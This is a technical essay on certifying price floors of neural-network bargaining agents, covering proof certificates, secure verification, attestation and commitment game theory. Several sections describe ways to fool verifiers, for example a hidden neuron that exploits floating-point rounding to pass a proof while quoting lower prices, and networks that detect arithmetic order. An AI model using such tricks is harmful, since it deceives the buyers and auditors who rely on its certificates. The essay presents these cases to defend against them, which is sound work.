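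The strongest reply concerns properties that are harder to build in. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the values of two bidders are 1 and 0 half the time, and 0.5 and a tiny amount otherwise. The best auction charges the first bidder 1 or 0.5 depending on the second's bid, and earns 0.75. Architectures that guarantee the winning condition by design can't lower the first bidder's price when the second bids more, so they earn only about 0.5. In tests with five bidders, the best of these architectures fell 3.3% short of the upper limit, while the networks that Guo and colleagues trained freely and then checked fell 0.87% short. A seller who wants to prove that a higher bid never lowers the price faces a similar choice between building that property in and checking it after training.

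Analysis also works on a network that somebody else built. The methods in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) certify policies after training and before deployment, so a marketplace could use them to check sellers' agents that it cannot edit. A seller who buys a policy needs them less, because it can clamp the prices in its own software.

The objection is correct for a seller that runs its own software, bargains over a single price and whose only requirement is never to offer below 52. The clamp takes less work than any verifier, and its guarantee covers more inputs. Such a seller should add the clamp whether or not it analyses the network, and should use the analysis to find out whether the clamp ever takes effect.

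## Producing a certificate that another party can check

A seller who has proved a floor may want to show the proof to a buyer, or to a marketplace that lists its agent. Neither should put much trust in the seller's word that a verifier returned "unsatisfiable", meaning that no input breaches the floor, because the seller has a reason to exaggerate and they can't see which file the seller tested. Even an honest "unsatisfiable" is hard to confirm. If a verifier finds a breach, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. But as Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, an "unsatisfiable" result usually comes with nothing that would expose a mistake in the verifier.

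### What the seller hands over

The other party needs the following items to check a floor:

- the network file, or a fingerprint of it
- the input region, with the rule that turns a bid and a clock reading into x1 and x2
- the floor, and any step that changes the price after the network, such as rounding
- the arithmetic and software that will run the network
- the proof

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string computed from the file. Changing one weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint also doesn't reveal the file's contents unless they are easy to guess. Policy A's weights are small round numbers, so a buyer could compute the fingerprints of many likely networks until one matched. The seller can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint.

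The buyer should read the input region before the proof. Policy B's offers fall below 52 only at bids above 0.8, so a seller could correctly prove a floor of 52 by limiting the proof to bids up to 0.8.

### Proofs that fail because of rounding

Policy A shows how a proof about real numbers can fail to hold for the program that makes the offers. At a bid of 0.36 with no time left, its exact offer is 60 + 7.2 − 7.2 = 60. A program that adds from left to right in 32-bit numbers first computes 67.2, which it has to round because this format can store only multiples of about 0.0000076 near 67. After the subtraction, the offer is about 59.999996. If the software then rounds down to whole cents, the buyer sees 59.99.

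A program that subtracts the two 7.2s first gets exactly 60. A certified floor of 60 is therefore true for that program and false for the other, although both run the same network file. Rounding errors in policy A's calculation always total less than 0.00002, so a floor of 59.99 is true for both. That floor is still enough to prove that the policy never offers below the seller's reservation value of 52.

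Errors this small matter when somebody looks for them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked image classifiers that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had declared safe against small changes to the pixels. They did this in three steps:

1. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove it safe.
2. They used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to a wrong answer.
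3. They made tiny random changes to that image, of up to 0.0000002 per pixel at a time, until the running program gave the wrong answer.

The experiment used 32 images from each of two datasets and five programs that compute the same network in different ways. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, and at least once against every program. It succeeded most often against a fast method with larger rounding errors, including on 25 of the 32 colour photographs.

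CROWN did not wrongly declare any of the borderline images safe here, because its bounds were too loose to prove any of them safe. But Jia and Rinard then designed a network that CROWN did wrongly declare safe, and they broke that network on all five programs. They also showed how to multiply a network's outputs until a rounding error is as large as an ordinary score.

A dishonest seller could do the same with a price. Suppose policy A offers y, and the seller adds a neuron d = ReLU(60 − y) and quotes y − 3,000,000 d. In exact arithmetic y is never below 60, so d is always zero and a price floor of 60 can be proved. In the left-to-right program, a bid of 0.36 with no time left makes d about 0.0000038, and the price falls to about 48.56. A buyer who tested the same file on software that adds in the other order would never see this drop.

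Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks. Certifying a floor slightly below the computed one therefore doesn't protect a buyer from a network designed to exploit rounding, though it is enough for an honest seller's policy A, whose rounding errors have a known limit.

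One remedy is a verifier that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up by enough to cover the running program's errors. Jia and Rinard suggest that such verifiers should specify which programs their results cover. According to its developers, PyRAT accounts for floating-point errors when running on a CPU.

Another remedy is to make the network compute in whole numbers. If X1 and X2 are the bid and the time left in hundredths, policy A's offer in tenths is

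600 + ReLU(2X1 − X2) − 2 ReLU(X1 − X2).

Every step is exact, so the floor of 60 holds in the program as well as in the mathematical proof. A trained policy would need its weights rounded first, and the seller would have to prove the floor for the rounded network.

Rounding can break other properties a seller might want to certify. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. This could invalidate a proof that a higher bid never lowers the price.

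### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 answers from Agate, a new entry, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers, nnenum had 58, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. The counts combine false breaches and false proofs. A buyer can catch a false breach by running the network, but usually can't catch a false proof that way.

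The contest organisers can catch a false proof only if some other verifier finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, a set of networks with planted counterexamples, avoids this problem because its designers know the right answers. Zhou and colleagues note that the designers can also hide the planted counterexamples from the people who write the verifiers. In the version used for the 2025 contest, every claim was false, so any reported proof was probably the result of a bug.

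Checking an answer with several verifiers helps less when they share code. For example, α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. The type of guarantee also matters. NNV and its successor n2v can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so the buyer needs to know which method produced the answer.

Another verifier, ACT, checks its bounds by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the outputs with them. A buyer who has the network can do the same. If the seller claims a floor of 55 for a box and the network offers 54 for an input in that box, either the bound is wrong or the buyer and seller are using different networks.

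The two sides should also agree in advance how to settle borderline cases. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke a limit only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one verifier could be right to claim a proof while another was right to claim a breach. In 2026, a counterexample counted against a claimed proof only if it broke the limit with no tolerance in one fixed version of the software. A seller and buyer could likewise name a reference program to decide whether an offer of 51.99999 is a breach.

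### A written proof for policy A

A written proof lets the buyer check the result without trusting the verifier. When a branch-and-bound verifier finishes, it already has everything the proof needs. The certificate lists the splits and, for each piece of the region, the multipliers that prove its bound.

For policy A, the certificate needs only the split on the sign of x1 − x2. The proof combines simple facts that follow from the limits of the box and the definition of a ReLU. Each fact has a multiplier, and adding up the multiplied facts gives the bound:

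| Piece | Fact | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | h1 ≥ 0 | 10 |
| | h2 = 0 | −20 |
| x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | h1 − 2x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 10 |
| | h2 − x1 + x2 = 0 | −20 |
| | x2 ≥ 0 | 10 |

In the first piece, the sum is 10 h1 − 20 h2 ≥ 0. In the second piece, it is

10(h1 − 2x1 + x2) − 20(h2 − x1 + x2) + 10x2 = 10 h1 − 20 h2 ≥ 0.

The offer is 60 + 10 h1 − 20 h2, so it is at least 60 in both pieces.

To check this certificate, the buyer confirms three things:

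1. The pieces cover the box. Every input has x1 − x2 at most zero or at least zero, so nothing is missing. In a larger proof the splits form a tree, and every split must have both of its sides.
2. Each fact is true in its piece.
3. Each inequality has a multiplier that is not negative, and the sum gives the formula for the offer. Equations can have multipliers of either sign.

The buyer doesn't need to know how the seller found the split or the multipliers. A poor choice can only lower the floor. Suppose the verifier's rounding had produced 9.99 instead of 10 for the first fact in the second piece. The checker can make up the missing 0.01 with the fact h1 ≥ 0, and the result is

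offer ≥ 60 − 0.02x1 + 10.01x2,

which gives a floor of 59.98. A verifier can therefore search with fast, inexact arithmetic, as long as the checker is exact. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses this division of labour, with a checker that accepts a certificate only after confirming it in exact fractions.

Proofs for larger networks usually also need the upper line of the triangle, so the certificate must also prove the limits on each neuron's sum. Isac and colleagues attach these smaller proofs to the tree as lemmas, and each lemma applies to one piece and everything split from it.

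Their proofs are also refutations, which assume a breach and derive a contradiction. For policy A, the proof would assume that the offer is below 52. Adding up the facts shows that the offer is at least 60, so 52 would have to be greater than 60. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that whenever the inequalities for a piece have no solution, there are multipliers that combine them into such a contradiction.

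### Programs that write and check proofs

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and tested it on the aircraft advice networks. Proof production succeeded in almost all cases and added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original problem.

The main difficulty is the proof's size. If a network has 300 neurons and the proof stores one 8-byte multiplier per neuron for each piece, a million pieces take 2.4 gigabytes. Verifiers also record many facts during the search that the final proof doesn't need. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed these facts in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, which made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but made the verifier take 7% to 20% longer.

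The buyer then has to trust the checker instead of the verifier. This is better because the checker is a much smaller program, but it matters who wrote it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou, and argues that checkers should ideally come with a proof of their correctness.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an early attempt at a certified proof checker, written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The checker uses exact arithmetic and offers several modes, because greater reliability usually makes it slower. At the time, its developers had proved only part of its correctness. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that later work produced the first certified proof checker for neural networks, and describes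 directly proving a mature verifier correct as nearly infeasible. *TorchLean* (2026) takes a similar approach in Lean, another system for machine-checked proofs. It treats outside verifiers as untrusted and checks the bounds and certificates they export.

The annual contest doesn't yet require proofs, although Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. A seller who prefers a verifier that doesn't write proofs can often build a proof afterwards by saving the list of final pieces and solving a linear program for each to get the multipliers. This would be slow for millions of pieces, but a policy with two or three inputs may need only a few.

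### Proving the floor without showing the weights

A seller usually doesn't want to hand over its network, because the weights reveal how it bargains. A buyer who had policy A's weights would see that the price is 60 at the deadline whatever the bid, and would wait. The written proof reveals almost as much, because its second piece implies that the offer is at least 60 + 10x2, which is what the policy offers there.

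Two parties can compute a bound together without either seeing the other's numbers. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, do this with a program called SecureCROWN. In bargaining, the seller would supply the weights and the buyer the input region:

1. The seller splits each weight w into a random number r and the remainder w − r. It keeps one share and sends the other to the buyer, who learns nothing from that share alone. The buyer splits its numbers in the same way.
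2. To add two hidden numbers, each side adds its own shares. To multiply them, the two sides exchange disguised values and use random numbers that a third party prepared in advance.
3. They run the backward pass on these shares, layer by layer.
4. The seller sends its share of the final bound, and the buyer adds its own share to get the result.

The hard part is choosing the lines for each neuron. CROWN normally checks whether the neuron is on, off or unstable, and making that choice on hidden numbers takes many slow comparisons. Song and colleagues replace it with one formula for the slope of both lines. If the neuron's sum lies between l and u,

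slope = ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + 0.0001).

This is 0 for a neuron that is always off, almost 1 for one that is always on, and almost u/(u − l) for an unstable one. The 0.0001 prevents division by zero.

For policy A, this method gives a floor of about 50 over the whole box, which is too low. SecureCROWN doesn't split regions, but the two sides could run it on the same four boxes as before. The floors would be about 55, 56.7, 60 and 60, which would prove that the policy never offers below 52 anywhere in the original box.

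Song and colleagues tested SecureCROWN on image classifiers with two to ten layers, and it gave the same verdict as ordinary CROWN in every case. A run took 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection, and the two sides exchanged 0.77 to 604 megabytes. The smallest network had two layers of 20 neurons, so the two sides should exchange about 3 megabytes over four runs on a bargaining policy of that size. Each run also uses up a fresh set of random numbers prepared beforehand, which took another 39 megabytes for the smallest network and 31 gigabytes for the largest.

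The method has several weaknesses for bargaining:

- It assumes that both sides follow the instructions and only try to learn more than they should. A seller has a reason to cheat, for example by entering the weights of a safer network. Song and colleagues estimated the cost of protection against cheating during the computation with general-purpose software. For a five-layer network, it raised the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the data exchanged from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. Their own program took 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes without that protection. Even with it, the seller could still start from the wrong weights.
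- The buyer learns the bound itself, and the seller can't see which region the buyer chose. A buyer could choose a region containing a single input and learn the exact offer there. The seller should therefore insist on a fixed list of boxes.
- The result convinces only the buyer who took part, and the next buyer needs a new run.
- The 0.0001 in the formula makes the lines slightly wrong. Song and colleagues say this could in principle change a verdict when the bound is very close to the limit, though it never did in their tests.

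A zero-knowledge proof could avoid a separate run with each buyer. It lets someone prove that they know numbers that satisfy a public condition without revealing the numbers. The seller would publish the fingerprint, the box and the floor, then prove that it knows weights that match the fingerprint and a certificate that the checker accepts for those weights. Any buyer could check this proof and would learn little besides the floor and the size of the network and certificate.

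The written certificate makes this plausible because the seller only has to prove the checker's simple arithmetic, not the verifier's whole search. The zero-knowledge systems that Song and colleagues cite prove that a network computed an output correctly, but they don't prove bounds over a region.

If a seller only needs to prove a price floor, it is easier to clamp the price in the last layer, show the buyer that layer, and keep the rest of the network secret.

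### Showing that the certified network makes the offers

A certificate covers only a specific policy file, so the seller could certify policy A and then bargain with policy B. There are three ways to link the certified file to the offers, but none gives a complete guarantee.

The simplest way for the seller to show that it used the certified policy is to publish a cryptographic hash of the policy file before the talks and the file itself afterwards. A buyer who recorded its bids and their times can then recompute every offer it received. This detects a substituted policy only after the deal, and it reveals the weights unless the two sides use an auditor they both trust. The recomputed offers may differ in the last digits if the buyer's software rounds differently. Any input that only the seller saw, such as its reservation value, must be in a record that the seller cannot change later.

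Attested hardware can show the buyer which program is running during the talks. Some processors have a protected area that loads a program and signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint, with a key built in by the manufacturer. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the certified program. This requires trusting the manufacturer, and researchers have broken protected areas of this kind. The seller could also run the certified program in the protected area and send prices from somewhere else, so the hardware needs to sign every offer. The signed program should include the clock, the rescaling of bids and the final rounding, because an error in any of these can take the policy outside its certified box.

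A proof of inference needs no special hardware. With each offer, the seller sends a new zero-knowledge proof that the network with the published fingerprint produces that price for the current bid and time. The buyer knows both inputs, so it can check that the seller used the right ones. Zero-knowledge proof systems generally work with whole numbers, so the certificate must cover the whole-number version of the network.

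With the clamp, the seller has much less to certify. The protected area needs to hold only a short program that takes a proposed price from any source, raises it to 52 if it is lower, and signs the result. The buyer can read the whole program, but the signature covers only the offers that pass through it, so the seller could still offer 50 by phone.

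## Whether a certified floor works as a bargaining commitment

A seller with a reservation value of 52 might prove a floor of 52 to keep its own software from making offers that would lose money. This works even if the buyer doesn't know about the proof. A floor of 60 also rules out profitable sales at prices such as 53 or 58, so the seller gains from it only if it persuades the buyer to stop waiting for a lower price. For that to happen, the buyer has to know about the floor and believe it.

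### Gaining from a restriction on oneself

The theory behind using a certified floor as a commitment goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which considers bargains where many prices are better for both sides than no deal. Both sides know that either would give way rather than lose the deal, so logic alone doesn't determine the price. A side that has visibly lost the ability to give way can get its preferred price.

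In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer can't convince the seller just by saying he won't go higher, because he would still gain from paying $18,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. The seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale. The bet works because the forfeit is larger than the $4,000 gap between the house's value to the buyer and his limit. With a forfeit of $3,000, he would still be better off paying $16,500 than losing the house.

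One of Schelling's examples is a buying agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A bargaining program with fixed weights is in a similar position. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) treats an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits its owner. Schelling stresses that the other side must be able to see and understand the commitment, since otherwise the committed party has given up flexibility for nothing.

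### What each floor is worth

Suppose the buyer values the good at 64, and each side knows the other's limit. They have 12 to divide, and an even split gives a price of 58, so each gains 6.

The Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction in economics, picks the available price with the largest product of the two sides' gains. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) uses it in a model where each side first commits to a share, which affects the divisions that remain possible. At 58 each side gains 6, so the product is 36. A floor of 60 rules out 58 and moves the price to 60, where the product is 8 × 4 = 32, the largest still available. Floors of 55 and 50 leave 58 available, so they don't change the price.

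For policy A, the price depends on how tight a proof the seller can show:

| Proof for policy A | Certified floor | Price | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 40 | 58 | 6 |
| Backward pass on the whole box | 50 | 58 | 6 |
| Backward pass on 4 boxes | 55 | 58 | 6 |
| Backward pass on 16 boxes | 59.5 | 59.5 | 7.5 |
| One split on a neuron | 60 | 60 | 8 |

Policy A makes the same offers in every row, and the rows differ only in what the buyer can check. A buyer who sees a certified floor of 55 has reason to hold out for 58, although policy A never offers a price that low. Tightening the proof does not raise the price until the certified floor passes 58. Beyond that, each extra unit of floor raises the price by one unit.

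The prices in the table assume that the buyer ignores a floor below 58. If the buyer instead treated the floor as the seller's new reservation value and split the remaining surplus, the price would be 59.5 with a floor of 55 and 62 with a floor of 60. But a buyer who knows the seller's real limit has no reason to pay 59.5 when the floor is 55, because the seller would still rather sell at 58 than not sell.

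A high floor can also prevent a sale. If the buyer values the good at 58, an even split gives a price of 55 and each side gains 3. With a floor of 60, no deal is possible and both sides lose that gain.

A seller usually has to choose the floor before it knows which buyer it will meet. Suppose a share s of buyers value the good at 64 and the rest at 58, and each buyer's value becomes known during the talks. Without a floor, the seller earns 6 from a buyer in the first group and 3 from one in the second. With a floor of 60, it earns 8 from the first and nothing from the second, which is better on average only if s is above 60%. With a floor of 57, it earns 6 and 5, which is better than no floor whatever the share. The floor of 57 also beats the floor of 60 unless s is above about 71%.

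### What has to hold for a certificate to bind

A floor of 60 can move the price only if all of these conditions hold:

- The certificate covers the bids the seller accepts as well as the offers it makes.
- It concerns the network that is making the offers.
- The seller cannot replace that network or overrule it.
- The buyer sees the certificate before committing itself.
- The talks stay inside the input region that the certificate covers.

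If a separate rule accepts bids of 58, the buyer can ignore policy A's offers and keep bidding 58, so the acceptance rule needs the same floor as the offers.

The buyer can never be completely sure that the certified network is making the offers, but it doesn't need to be. Suppose the buyer values the item at 64, has one final bid, and believes with probability q that the seller's floor of 60 is real. If the floor isn't real, the seller will accept 58. Bidding 60 gains the buyer 4 for certain, while bidding 58 gains 6 with probability 1 − q, so 60 is the better bid when q is above one third. The threshold rises to two thirds for a floor of 62 and approaches one for a floor just under 64, so a higher floor requires stronger evidence that it is real.

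A buyer who can make several bids might try 58 first and raise it to 60 after a refusal. Unless delay is expensive, the buyer loses little by trying the lower bid, and the floor holds only if the software refuses it.

Policy A's floor of 60 holds for every possible bid, including bids outside the input region, but not when the clock runs below zero. If the talks overrun by a fifth of the scheduled time, the offer can fall to 58, so a buyer who can delay the talks can get around the floor. The seller therefore has to end the talks on time and accept that some will end without a sale.

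### When the seller can take the floor back

Suppose the buyer bids 58 and won't go higher. The seller's owner gains 6 by switching off the policy and accepting, and gains nothing by letting the policy reject the bid. A proof about the network doesn't change this incentive.

If overruling the network carries a penalty above 6, the owner does better to refuse 58. A penalty of 8 is enough to make the owner refuse every bid below 60, by the same reasoning as for Schelling's bet. A penalty of 5 is worse than none, because the owner still accepts 58 but gains only 1 instead of 6.

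*Commitment Tactics*, a 2009 chapter, defines partial commitments as revocable but sometimes costly to revoke. In Muthoo's model, both sides make such commitments at the same time. A player's share of the gain rises with its marginal cost of revoking, which is the cost of each further step away from its stated position.

In the price example, suppose the owner pays c for every unit it goes below 60. It accepts a bid b when b − 52 is greater than c(60 − b). With c = 3, it accepts anything above 58, so the floor doesn't help against a buyer who was going to pay 58 anyway. With c = 7, it accepts only bids above 59. Raising c moves the effective floor closer to 60 but never all the way there.

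The commitment also fails if whoever would collect the penalty agrees to waive it. Schelling points out that the seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the buyer's bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party would get nothing from a sale at $16,000, so it has reason to agree. A marketplace that holds a seller's deposit might waive the penalty for the same reason. Schelling suggests betting with many people, who would be hard to bring together, or with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

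A seller's reputation, like a deposit, can make it unprofitable to sell below the floor. Suppose a seller has 1,000 identical items, and one public sale at 58 would lead every later buyer to expect 58. That sale would earn 6 but cost about 2,000 in later sales. Schelling notes that this works only if outsiders can see both the original position and the final deal. If prices stay private, the seller can make exceptions without losing its reputation.

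The owner could also keep the price at 60 and add free delivery worth 3, which lowers the effective price to 57 without violating the certificate. Schelling describes a similar workaround in wage talks, where an employer replaces part of a wage with benefits that are hard to convert into money. He observes that this weakens the commitment, so a serious floor has to cover everything of value in the deal.

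### When the buyer sees the certificate too late, or unclearly

Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter. Each can write a final offer that becomes binding when signed. If the letters cross, both are bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale. The same problem arises if a seller publishes a floor of 60 after the buyer has bound itself to pay at most 56.

A certified floor works as a commitment only if the person who can read the certificate can also change the buyer's behaviour. Many bargaining agents cannot read one. Policy A, for example, has no input for a certificate, so a buyer's certified ceiling would not change any of its offers. Schelling argues that a party known to be out of reach has an advantage, because the other side cannot talk it out of its position. But two such programs, each with a fixed limit, cannot react to a conflict between them.

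In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player observes the first player's choice with even slight noise. A second player who is sure what the first has chosen will treat any contrary signal as an error and won't react to it.

The price example shows a milder version. Suppose the seller can choose a floor of 58 or 60, and one certificate in a hundred shows the wrong number. If the buyer expects 58, it treats a certificate of 60 as a misprint and bids 58. A seller with a floor of 60 would then lose the sale, so the seller does better to choose 58. If the buyer expects 60, it bids 60, and that expectation is also self-fulfilling. If certificates were always accurate, 60 would be the only possible price. With errors, the seller can still get 60 but is no longer guaranteed it.

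van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result depends on players never randomising. His game always has an equilibrium with random choices that is close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. An experiment, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used four versions of a similar game with signals of different quality, and found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. Slight noise therefore seems unlikely to ruin a certificate. Buyers can check a written proof exactly, so most of the remaining doubt concerns which program is running.

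### What a published floor reveals

A seller can keep the proof private and still get its full protection, but publishing it may lower the price. Suppose a buyer who values the good at 64 believes the seller's limit is 56 and expects to split the difference at 60. If the seller publishes a floor of 52 and the buyer takes it for the seller's limit, the expected price falls to 58. If a looser proof certified a floor of only 50 and the buyer again took it for the limit, the expected price would be 57.

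A floor of 60 reveals less. The buyer can infer that the seller's reservation value is at most 60, since a sensible seller wouldn't certify a floor at which it loses money, but the buyer can't tell how far below 60 the value is. The floor may still make the buyer suspect that the seller is bluffing about its costs.

The seller can avoid disclosing its reservation value r if its network takes r as an input. A proof that the offer is at least r for every r between 45 and 58 shows a marketplace that the policy is sound, and reveals only the range. But the buyer doesn't learn which r the seller is using, so the proof protects the seller from offering too low without committing it to a particular floor.

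Sometimes both sides would gain from revealing their limits. If the seller's limit is 52 and the buyer's is 58, a floor of 60 prevents a sale that they could have made by sharing their limits honestly. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies programs that reveal private information only to certain other programs. It gives examples in which conditional revelation allows an efficient outcome but unconditional revelation does not.

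A seller's program could reveal its limit only to a program that reveals its own and is bound to trade at the midpoint. If the seller's limit is 52 and the buyer's is 58, the price would be 55. The seller would gain by claiming a limit of 57, which would raise the price to 57.5, so each side needs evidence of the other's limit, such as a dealer's written bid. Schelling makes the same point about audited accounts, which can prove a true statement about costs but not a false one.

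### When both sides commit

If the seller can certify a floor, the buyer can certify a ceiling. Suppose that each side has to choose, before seeing the other's choice, whether to commit. The seller can set a floor of 60 and the buyer a ceiling of 56. The table gives the price, then the seller's gain and the buyer's gain:

| | Buyer stays flexible | Buyer sets a ceiling of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays flexible | 58 (6 and 6) | 56 (4 and 8) |
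| Seller sets a floor of 60 | 60 (8 and 4) | No sale (0 and 0) |

Each side wants to commit if the other stays flexible, and to stay flexible if the other commits. The game has one equilibrium in which only the seller commits, one in which only the buyer does, and one in which each side commits with probability one third. In this last equilibrium, one negotiation in nine ends without a sale and each side gains 5.33 on average, less than the 6 each would get if neither could commit.

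If commitments are visible, the side that publishes first wins, so both have a reason to publish early. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the danger of such a race between AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

Disagreement is still possible when each side would lose something by backing down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which each side has private information about how much it would lose by revoking its commitment. When large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium of the model includes some chance of disagreement. A plausible explanation is that each side expects the other to be able to back down easily, so both make tough demands, and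 occasionally both have too much to lose by backing down. A buyer who doesn't know how hard it would be for the seller to replace its network is in a similar position.

Competing commitments may also cancel out. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models commitment as a cost of conceding that depends on the players' demands. In the model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. As conceding becomes very expensive, the model predicts the Kalai bargaining solution, which keeps the two sides' gains in a fixed proportion. In the price example, equal proportions give 58, the same price as with no commitments.

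### Programs that respond to each other's commitments

A fixed floor of 60 stays the same whatever the buyer does. A program can also commit a player to a strategy that depends on the other side's program. In a 2004 model by Moshe Tennenholtz, as Kalai and colleagues describe it, two players submit programs at the same time, and each program reads the other before choosing a strategy. This leads to better outcomes than ordinary play, though not always to fully efficient ones.

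Kalai and colleagues extend the idea to any device that chooses a player's action based on the other player's device. They show that if the set of devices is rich enough, every feasible division that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself is an equilibrium outcome.

A price of 58 can be an equilibrium in this way:

- The seller's program sells at 58 to a buyer's program that is committed to paying 58, and otherwise refuses anything below 64.
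- The buyer's program pays 58 to that seller's program, and otherwise refuses anything above 52.

If the seller switches to a program with a floor of 60, the buyer's program refuses to pay more than 52, and the seller loses its gain of 6. Neither side can do better by changing only its own program. The same construction works with 55 or 62 in place of 58, so conditional commitments can prevent deadlock without determining the price.

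Conditional commitments also have to produce a definite result. Kalai and colleagues describe two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's, which no pair of prices can satisfy. They avoid the problem by having each commitment device respond to the text of the other's commitment rather than to the resulting price.

A certified floor shows the other side only that the seller's program never offers below its reservation value. A buyer who wants to condition its strategy on that program also needs to know how the program would respond to different buyers.

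### Renegotiating after a deadlock

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose programs that keep their original demands but have a procedure for dealing with a deadlock. In the simplest version, a program does the following:

1. Check whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, play the original strategy.
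2. Work out the result if both programs played their original strategies.
3. Apply a rule that replaces a bad result with one that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If both programs' rules give the same replacement, play it. Otherwise, play the original strategies.

With a floor of 60 and a ceiling of 56, the original result is no sale. If both rules replace that with a sale at 58, each side gains 6. If the seller's rule gives 59 and the buyer's gives 57, the programs deadlock again.

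DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program announce a set of replacements it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the seller would accept prices from 57 to 64 and the buyer prices from 52 to 59, an agreed selection rule picks a price from the overlap, 57 to 59. If the sets don't overlap, there is still no sale.

They then prove that, under their assumptions, each player gets at least its payoff in its least favourable efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

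In the price example, this guarantee gives neither side more than it would get from no sale. If prices can run from 52 to 64, the seller's least favourable efficient outcome is a sale at 52 and the buyer's is a sale at 64, and each gains zero from its own worst outcome. Schelling noted this feature of buying and selling in 1956, and added that in many other kinds of bargaining even the worst acceptable deal is much better than stalemate.

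The guarantee has some value if deadlock is expensive. If each side pays 2 in storage and fees after a failed negotiation, the guarantee saves each side 2. It also has value if a marketplace allows only prices between 55 and 61. Each side then gains at least 3 from any permitted sale, so the guarantee is worth 3 to each. A coin toss between a sale at 58 and no sale would also give each side 3 on average.

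The marketplace example also shows why neither side loses bargaining power by agreeing to this fallback. The seller can add to its acceptable set only outcomes that give the buyer exactly 3, the least the buyer would get from any permitted sale. The buyer does the same for the seller. The two additions overlap at the coin toss, which gives each side no more than it would get from its worst permitted sale.

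The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Each program can read the other's code exactly, and every program finishes running.
- Both players know all the payoffs, which here means that each knows the other's limit.
- The players choose their programs independently.
- Neither player expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the fallback outcomes.
- When a player is indifferent, it includes more outcomes in its set.
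- If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for both as the current result, the selection rule never leaves either of them worse off.

The method requires known payoffs, which brings back the problem of disclosure, although DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that they can extend it to private information.

In the agenda, DiGiovanni doubts some of the other assumptions and plans to examine what happens when one side commits first and whether the belief about punishment is realistic. DiGiovanni also says the version with sets of outcomes needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. A buyer who knows that deadlock will lead to a tolerable fallback has less reason to moderate its ceiling, and a seller who knows this has less reason to moderate its floor.

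One safeguard in the agenda, participation independence, requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side agrees to renegotiate. Output-range analysis might be able to check part of this. Suppose the seller's network had a third input, equal to 1 if the buyer has agreed to renegotiate and 0 if not. A verifier could compare two copies of the network, as in the earlier properties about pairs of runs, and try to prove that for any bid and time in the box, the offer with a 1 is never higher than the offer with a 0.

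Foreknowledge independence is stricter than participation independence. It requires the agent to make the same demands it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. A seller that expects the fallback to soften any deadlock could train a policy with a floor of 62 instead of 60, violating foreknowledge independence while still satisfying participation independence. No proof about the finished network can rule this out, because it would require knowing which network the seller would otherwise have trained.
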